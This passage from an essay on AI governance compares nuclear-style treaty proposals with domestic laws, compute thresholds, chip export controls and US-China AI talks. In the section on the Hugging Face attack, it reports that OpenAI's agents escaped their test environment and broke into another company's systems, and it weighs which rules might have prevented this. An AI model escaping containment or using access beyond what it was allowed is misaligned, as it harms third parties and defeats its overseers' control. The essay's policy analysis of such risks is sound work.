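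AI insurers would start with much less knowledge, because they have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident. And insurance payouts can't remedy a disaster that leaves no survivors. Trout limits this proposal to losses that insurers could cover and doesn't offer it as a substitute for regulation.

None of these proposals needs a treaty, and all of them are aimed at companies. *Catastrophic Liability* explicitly compares AI with civilian nuclear power rather than the arms race, because many objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons don't apply to power plants. Nuclear-trained experts have recommended domestic rules too. Gibbons wants oversight of every organization involved in advanced AI, Panda and LaRoche would put domestic governance first, and Afina and Lewis began with product regulation.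 Nuclear-inspired proposals as a whole therefore don't neglect companies, though those for international agreements may.

### International schemes that depend on national law

Three of the best-known international proposals make domestic regulation a condition of membership, though they differ in how much they ask of companies.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To earn a certificate, a country would have to license AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute (for example, 10^24 FLOP), the companies that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The compute and chip limits fit together well, because a data center small enough to escape licensing would need roughly a month or more to train a model that requires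 a license. A thousand H100s at 40 percent utilization would take about 29 days to do 10^24 FLOP.

A developer would describe its plans to the national regulator before training and have the model's risks evaluated. The regulator would also control access to the finished model. Data centers would have to refuse service to unlicensed companies.

Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues based this arrangement mainly on the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping and combat money laundering. They preferred it to an IAEA-style agency partly because foreign inspectors inside the leading AI companies might learn the companies' secrets. The import ban would be difficult to enforce, since a customs officer can't tell which model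 helped to write a piece of software. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods.

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024), a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, asks less of companies. Member governments would make them meet common safety standards aimed only at global catastrophes, probably starting with tests for dangerous capabilities before release. A model that passed would be outside the agreement. Each government would write the standards into its own law, and an international body and the other members would check on that government. O'Keefe doesn't say what should happen to a company that breaks the rules, but a government that failed to enforce them could be expelled and cut off from advanced chips.

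*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, University of Cambridge, 2025) sets out the most detailed duties for companies. At first, companies would tell the government before large training runs. Later they might have to submit a safety case, as the builders of nuclear plants do, and wait for approval. They would also have to protect their models from theft, report how they use their data centers, and share their safety tests with a regulator that could block a release.

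Under Belfield's scheme, a government could stop a company that refused to comply from collecting enough advanced chips to train a frontier model. An international agency would monitor compliance, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" would keep such chips from countries that the agency hadn't found compliant. He argues that companies can't easily get around this by stockpiling, because chips go out of date quickly.

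| Scheme | What a company must do | Who enforces it | If the company refuses | If its country refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | Get licenses for large models, for itself and for large data centers | National regulator | Penalties, loss of license and no access to licensed data centers | Loses markets and possibly chips |
| Chips for Peace | Meet safety standards for frontier models | National regulator | Left to national law | Expulsion and loss of advanced chips |
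| Secure Chips Agreement | Give notice, assess risks, protect models, report computer use, share tests | National regulator, with international monitoring | Can't collect enough chips, and the government may halt its training run | Can't import advanced chips |

These schemes clearly require governments to regulate their own developers. But they all work best against countries that need something from the others. The four leading frontier developers O'Keefe lists are all American, and the United States also designs the best chips, so it is less vulnerable to a chip embargo than any other country. The threat of an import ban, which Trager and colleagues propose, would probably matter more to Washington because American companies could lose foreign customers for their AI products.

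Governments may also regulate their own companies too leniently. After Fukushima, an inquiry for the Japanese parliament found that the regulator had colluded with the plant's owner. O'Keefe sees the same danger for AI, because a government may want its leading company to win a race for military or economic power. He says his scheme works best if most developers are private and their governments regulate them in good faith.

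The schemes work less well for models that anyone can copy. A regulator could stop a company from publishing a dangerous model only if the rules covered that model. Belfield uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the open models DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth of that to train. He assumed that advanced AI would keep needing enormous amounts of compute, and warned that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms changed that. Trager and colleagues' lower threshold would have covered both models. It would also cover many more companies, and compliance costs would matter more to a small company than to Google.

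### What the proposals leave out

The charge of neglect is more accurate for some other proposals. MIRI's draft treaty covers chips and inspections in much more detail than how a government should license or punish a developer. The agreement Daley imagines between the United States and China isn't about domestic regulation. Under the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a company matters mainly as the owner of a data center that a foreign government might attack.

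Even the proposals that cover companies in detail focus on catastrophes. O'Keefe leaves lesser risks to each country. Belfield sets aside copyright, liability and antitrust. Trager and colleagues say their approach could deal with harms "from algorithmic bias to threats to public safety", but they focus on the largest models. A program that unfairly rejects job applicants can run on an office computer, so a compute threshold would not apply to it.

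They do see some need to protect consumers. They think American consumer protection and liability laws have serious gaps, and they want new penalties for companies that break safety standards. But requiring a license to train large models would do little for someone whom a chatbot talks into a bad loan.

Wasil and colleagues' examples of risk limits include 1 in 10,000 for AI causing a widespread increase in discrimination and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock from automation. It is odd to ask one developer to prove it meets such limits. Whether workers lose their jobs, for example, depends on what thousands of employers do with AI and on how governments respond, which a developer doesn't control.

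O'Keefe also worries that people who depend on wages could lose their income. He proposes that the countries that gain most from AI share the benefits with other countries, perhaps as cash or cheaper access to models. This could help a poor country without helping an American whose employer has replaced her with software.

An international agreement doesn't have to cover all of this. A country can ban discriminatory hiring software on its own, but it needs other countries' help to protect itself from a dangerous model trained abroad. The omissions matter more if governments treat a plan for preventing catastrophes as a complete AI policy.

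### Would either have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

A treaty based on chip accounting would probably not have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping their test environment and breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. Inspectors would have found OpenAI's chips where they belonged. Limits on training apply when a developer builds a model, but this harm came from running an existing one. An inspector reading the logs might have mistaken the attack for an ordinary test by an approved company.

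A much stricter treaty, such as MIRI's draft, could have prevented the attack by stopping the model from being trained. But its limit on training would also have ruled out GPT-4 in 2023 and nearly all of today's leading models, which is a lot to give up to avoid one break-in. Someone who expects the next escape to be far worse may think the limit is justified.

Nuclear law also includes a treaty from 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, in which states agreed to warn each other when an accident could send dangerous radiation across a border. A similar agreement for AI would help if agents attacked computers in another country. It would have added little here, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both headquartered in the United States.

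A domestic rule could have dealt with the test itself. American reactor operators have to check their containment buildings for leaks before startup and at intervals afterwards. A regulator could likewise require AI companies to hire outsiders to try to break out of a test environment before putting dangerous agents in it. The outsiders might have found the way out that the agents used, but they could also have missed it if the agents were better hackers. The company would therefore still need to watch the test and be able to stop it quickly.

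Incident reporting would have come too late to help Hugging Face, but an early warning could have led other developers to check their own test environments. Reporting works only if the company notices that something has escaped.

Under strict liability, Hugging Face could claim damages without proving that OpenAI had been careless. Trout's version might not apply, because it covers only events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and lawyers could argue for years about whether this one qualified. Compulsory insurance might have helped more by giving an insurer a reason to inspect the test environment beforehand.

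The security rules in the three international schemes mainly protect models from theft, which leaves a gap, because the problem in July was keeping the agents contained. Blocking a model's release doesn't help when the harm happens during testing. The schemes also call for more testing of dangerous capabilities, which would create more chances for an escape. The gap is easy to fill on paper, because Belfield would already have companies describe their testing plans before a training run, and a regulator could refuse permission if the plans for containment were poor.

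An American rule would not bind a laboratory in another country, whose AI agents could reach Hugging Face just as easily. An international scheme could help by making safe testing a condition for buying chips or selling AI products. Governments would first have to agree on what counts as a properly sealed test.

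## Has AI governance moved toward treaties?

Governments have agreed on very little about AI. The main AI treaty they have written concerns human rights, and the talks between Washington and Beijing are not about limits on AI. As of early December 2026, the rules developers had to obey came almost entirely from national and state law and from the European Union, whose regulations bind companies directly.

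### Laws that bind developers

| Law | Whom it binds | Compute threshold | Main duties for the largest models | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that sell or use AI in the EU, wherever they are based | 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above the threshold, with the heaviest duties for those earning over $500 million a year | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
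| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies as in California | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |

The EU AI Act grew out of European product safety law, which also covers lifts and toys. It sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do, so software that screens job applicants can count as high-risk however little compute went into it. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and presumes that one trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes, which an arms control treaty would probably cover first.

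California's SB 53 requires companies to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 315 in Illinois is also a state measure. Neither has a foreign government as a party or provides for one country's inspectors to enter another's data centers.

Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-4 and GPT-5 above the European threshold but below the American one, and the open models DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 below both.

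### Where the thresholds came from

A compute threshold looks a lot like the IAEA's significant quantity, because both are fixed amounts of something countable. If nuclear practice led AI law to regulate things that can be counted, its influence is most likely to appear in these thresholds.

During the Cold War, Western governments restricted exports of fast computers, partly because weapons designers used them to simulate nuclear explosions. In 1996, American supercomputers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. The next year, Congress required exporters to notify the government before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to countries that raised proliferation concerns. Ordinary computers soon exceeded that limit, and by 2002 the government had raised it to 190,000 MTOPS.

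Nuclear policy helped bring computing speed into law long before anyone regulated chatbots. But the AI thresholds count the total operations in a training run, a measure that came from AI research. In 2018, OpenAI published an analysis of how fast compute was growing in the largest training runs, and Epoch AI later collected estimates for hundreds of models. Researchers had found that models improved fairly predictably with more compute, so the total gave a rough idea of a model's abilities before anyone tested it.

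President Biden's executive order of October 2023 turned this measure into a rule. Companies had to tell the government about very fast computing clusters and about training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. That December, EU negotiators agreed on 10^25, which was low enough to include GPT-4. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California lawmakers had already put its figure of 10^26 in a 2024 bill. The governor vetoed that bill, but California later used the figure in SB 53, and New York adopted it too.

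No public record shows that a nuclear-trained expert chose either number. A nuclear specialist may have advised the White House privately, but the order's drafters didn't need one to find a measure that AI researchers already used.

The thresholds also serve a different purpose from the IAEA's. IAEA inspectors use the significant quantity to judge whether missing plutonium matters. A developer in California adds up its own computing operations to find out whether it has to publish a safety framework, and no state inspector counts its chips. American banking law has similar thresholds, with stricter supervision for banks whose assets exceed a certain amount.

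### Chip controls and a voluntary accord

American export controls on chips are closer to nuclear practice. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has restricted sales to China of chips above set performance levels, and its stated reasons included China's use of advanced computing in nuclear weapons work. Chris McGuire worked on nuclear arms control before moving to chip policy. The controls focus on states and on assets officials can count. But China never agreed to them, and they don't limit how much AI the United States can build.

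In January 2025 the Biden administration published a broader rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries and required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule amounted to a worldwide rationing system run by the United States alone. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

The Trump administration later tightened the controls on China. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November 2026, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. China could still buy Nvidia's H200 under license. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it had ordered few of them while trying to build its own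 supply chain, in which he thought it was probably many years behind. (He has an interest in saying that the controls work.)

Export controls now also apply to models. According to an essay in the magazine Persuasion, by late June 2026 the administration had used them to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which forced the company to disable both Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos.

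The administration preferred non-binding promises when dealing with American companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, though Trump described it as "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

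The American nuclear industry also partly polices itself, but its institute can report an uncooperative company to a regulator that can shut the plant. The accord has no such regulator. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, dismissed the planned meeting with the executives as marketing, in VirasoroVirtual's *Ro Khanna pide un tratado entre EE.UU. y China* (2026) ("Ro Khanna asks for a treaty between the US and China"). He asked why anyone should trust profit-seeking companies to decide what is safe.

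### A treaty about human rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The signatories that September included the European Union, Britain and the United States. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, to take effect.

Countries that join the convention must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each country can apply the convention's rules or take other measures that achieve the same purpose. Countries report their actions to a conference of all the members. The convention doesn't limit compute or give anyone the right to inspect a data center.

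The treaty shows that AI governance has moved somewhat toward treaties. But it grew out of human rights and data protection agreements, and it excludes national defense. Members don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It therefore covers little of what arms control specialists usually work on.

The United Nations hasn't created an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency either. In August 2025 its General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. These are closer to the climate panel that Afina and Lewis recommended as a model in 2023, when they argued against copying nuclear safeguards.

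### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, began official talks on AI as part of trade negotiations. The talks would be the best evidence that AI governance was moving toward arms control if they were about limits. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the two sides held their first AI dialogue at the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The China-US AI dialogue begins"), on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, names Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng as the dialogue's leaders.

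A treasury secretary and a vice premier who handles trade held the talks. They are unlikely choices for a negotiation shaped by arms control, though nuclear specialists may have prepared papers for them.

After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House in September, their governments announced a dialogue on AI and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House, which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and China's State Council, which called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The article's headline compares the reporting channel to a nuclear hotline, but the passages quoted from the two governments don't make that comparison.

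The AI dialogue is a confidence-building measure, comparable to those Washington and Moscow adopted for nuclear weapons. Such measures try to make accidents and misunderstandings less dangerous without reducing anyone's weapons. As War on the Rocks recounts, the two governments set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987. They extended the centers' work to cyber crises in 2013. Confidence-building measures are voluntary, so a government can abandon them easily. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. The AI dialogue may have borrowed from nuclear history, but it has no verification or enforcement.

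Bessent described its purpose in a speech on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in his prepared remarks that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also wanted to prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems. Testing models before release is closer to what domestic regulators ask of companies than to what arms inspectors do.

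Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover an autonomous drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

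VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included Trump and Xi's promise to keep humans in control of military AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the promise will work. It is broader than the 2024 Biden-Xi statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the public knows of it only from a television interview.

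According to 聯合新聞網, the two governments confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue, which they were preparing within the same trade framework. News searches found no report that it took place. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the newspaper that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

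Trump had already made an agreement on limits unlikely. VirasoroVirtual reports that on the morning of his September meeting with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence exactly where it was, and that China agreed. According to VOA, he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

### The new calls for treaties

Politicians and campaigners outside the government want much more. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, told CBS on 20 September that winning an AI war would be like winning a nuclear war, a catastrophe for civilization. El Diario NY's *Ro Khanna pide a Trump y Xi un acuerdo* (2026) ("Ro Khanna asks Trump and Xi for an agreement") reports that he compared an AI agreement to arms control treaties and wanted international oversight and checks on data centers. Its principle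 would be "trust but verify", the Russian proverb that Reagan made famous in his dealings with Moscow.

Khanna proposes to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human training. He also wants safeguards against using AI to make biological or nuclear weapons. On NBC a week later, he called for a treaty that is "both enforceable and verifiable" and includes monitoring of frontier laboratories, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*.

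In letters to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, Khanna asked whether they would accept inspections by a nongovernmental agency if the countries signed a treaty. Using nongovernmental inspectors would differ from both nuclear models, because states run the IAEA, and American and Russian officials inspected each other's missiles. Khanna also went directly to companies, which critics say nuclear-style proposals neglect. The companies didn't respond to requests for comment, and Khanna had not expected full answers.

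Khanna was a lawyer and a Commerce Department official before he entered Congress, so he isn't nuclear-trained. He told NBC that many engineers and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic supported him, and he planned to meet 10 to 15 employees of the two companies that day. They may have told him what they wanted, but he had already made his proposal, so the meeting isn't evidence of where it came from.

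Khanna admits that such a treaty is unlikely soon, and for now proposes a working group of American and Chinese experts. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the committee, doubts that China would comply with an agreement. The ban would also be hard to apply. Khanna says nobody can build the systems he wants to prohibit, but companies already use AI in their research, and negotiators would have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

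Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai made a more modest proposal, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a September Reuters report in The Straits Times. Both took part in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have held since 2019.

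Sisson and Jiang worry that an AI system could interfere with nuclear command networks or launch a cyberattack, leaving a government minutes to decide whether its rival meant to attack. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack those systems. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and protection for energy, finance and healthcare.

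Jiang's request for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" may be the most useful part. Without one, the two governments could use the same phrase while giving their machines very different degrees of autonomy. Bessent's two versions of the Shenzhen promise show how easily that could happen.

The subject of these proposals is closely tied to nuclear weapons, and Reuters says they raise questions long associated with arms control. But Reuters describes no inspectors or limits on AI training. Sisson's and Jiang's current jobs also don't show whether either was trained in nuclear policy. Neither government has officially endorsed the proposals, though both have since agreed to an incident channel and to some human involvement in military AI. It is hard to know how much credit Sisson and Jiang deserve for those agreements, because Biden and Xi had already agreed on human control of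 nuclear weapons, and American officials were proposing an incident channel before the September summit.

The most ambitious proposals would ban superintelligence altogether. In the Persuasion essay, Andrea Miotti, founder of the nonprofit ControlAI, calls for an international ban. Like Sastry and colleagues, he thinks governments could enforce limits because large data centers are easy to spot and few companies can make advanced chips. He compares this to nuclear weapons, which also depend on a traceable industrial process. Under his proposal, countries that signed would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone outside the agreement who tried to build superintelligence.

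Miotti's biography mentions no nuclear career, and his grasp of nuclear history is loose. He writes that a "trust but verify" system would resemble how governments have handled nuclear deterrence, but verification is part of arms control, not deterrence, which rests on threats. He notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although Panda and LaRoche, who come from the nuclear field, think luck had a lot to do with that. He is more careful about AI, conceding that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years, which he gives as a reason to act quickly.

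Support for a ban comes from a wide range of people. Miotti lists former national security adviser Susan Rice, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, among those who called for one in the fall of 2025. Rice and Mullen must have dealt with nuclear policy in those jobs, but neither made a career of it. Senator Bernie Sanders has backed a deal with China like Khanna's. MIRI, whose draft treaty is the most detailed of these plans, came from AI safety research.

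In November, Alexandr Wang, who helped propose deterring AI projects with sabotage and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about the danger of losing control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared it and called for domestic legislation, writing that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, according to VOA.

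### Did treaty work take resources from domestic law?

Horowitz and Kahn complained in 2025 that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time and energy that could go to better solutions. They could be right even though governments haven't adopted an arms control treaty for AI, because people can spend years on a proposal that fails.

The politicians in this debate don't seem to treat domestic law and international agreements as alternatives. Khanna supports a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause some advanced AI development. He is also planning a Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). In December he told a shadow hearing, an unofficial session without the powers of a regular one, that Congress should regulate and tax AI to protect jobs (Prokerala,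 *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs*). Miotti likewise wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and seek an international agreement.

Domestic regulation has also had opponents more powerful than treaty designers. California's governor vetoed the 2024 bill after heavy lobbying by technology companies. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to block state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the plan by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. None of this opposition depended on the influence of nuclear treaties.

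Some technical work serves both domestic law and treaties. Methods for estimating training compute help a state decide which companies its law covers, and they would help inspectors enforce a treaty. If a foundation pays for such work, it is hard to say how much of the money went to treaties. But inspectors in a rival's data centers would also need to guard against a hostile government, which a state regulator mostly doesn't have to do. Money for that work could come at the expense of work on domestic law.

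There seems to be no published count of grants, jobs or staff time that separates the two kinds of work. The few hints we have don't suggest that treaties took over. The Alva Myrdal Centre's AI working group was still looking for money when it announced itself in January 2025, and Stephen Herzog wrote that scholars of nuclear disarmament often struggle to get funding. Perry World House hopes that AI's momentum will help nuclear diplomacy, and thinks there may be more room for agreements where AI and nuclear weapons meet than elsewhere in either field. If funders acted on this view, attention would shift from AI to nuclear risks. That could also leave less for consumer protection or company audits, but Horowitz and Kahn described a different kind of displacement.

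Showing that treaty work displaced domestic work would take several years of records of what funders and organizations did, including amounts as well as shares. A chart of shares alone could mislead. In a hypothetical case, if spending on AI governance grew from $10 million to $40 million while the treaty share rose from 10 to 30 percent, domestic work would fall from 90 to 70 percent of the total, but its budget would more than triple, from $9 million to $28 million.

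Researchers would also need to know what people would otherwise have done. A congressional aide who spends a month on treaty language, for example, would probably have worked on other legislation. Researchers could test this by finding a funder that suddenly started paying for treaty verification, then checking whether the groups it supported dropped domestic projects and whether anyone else took over those projects.
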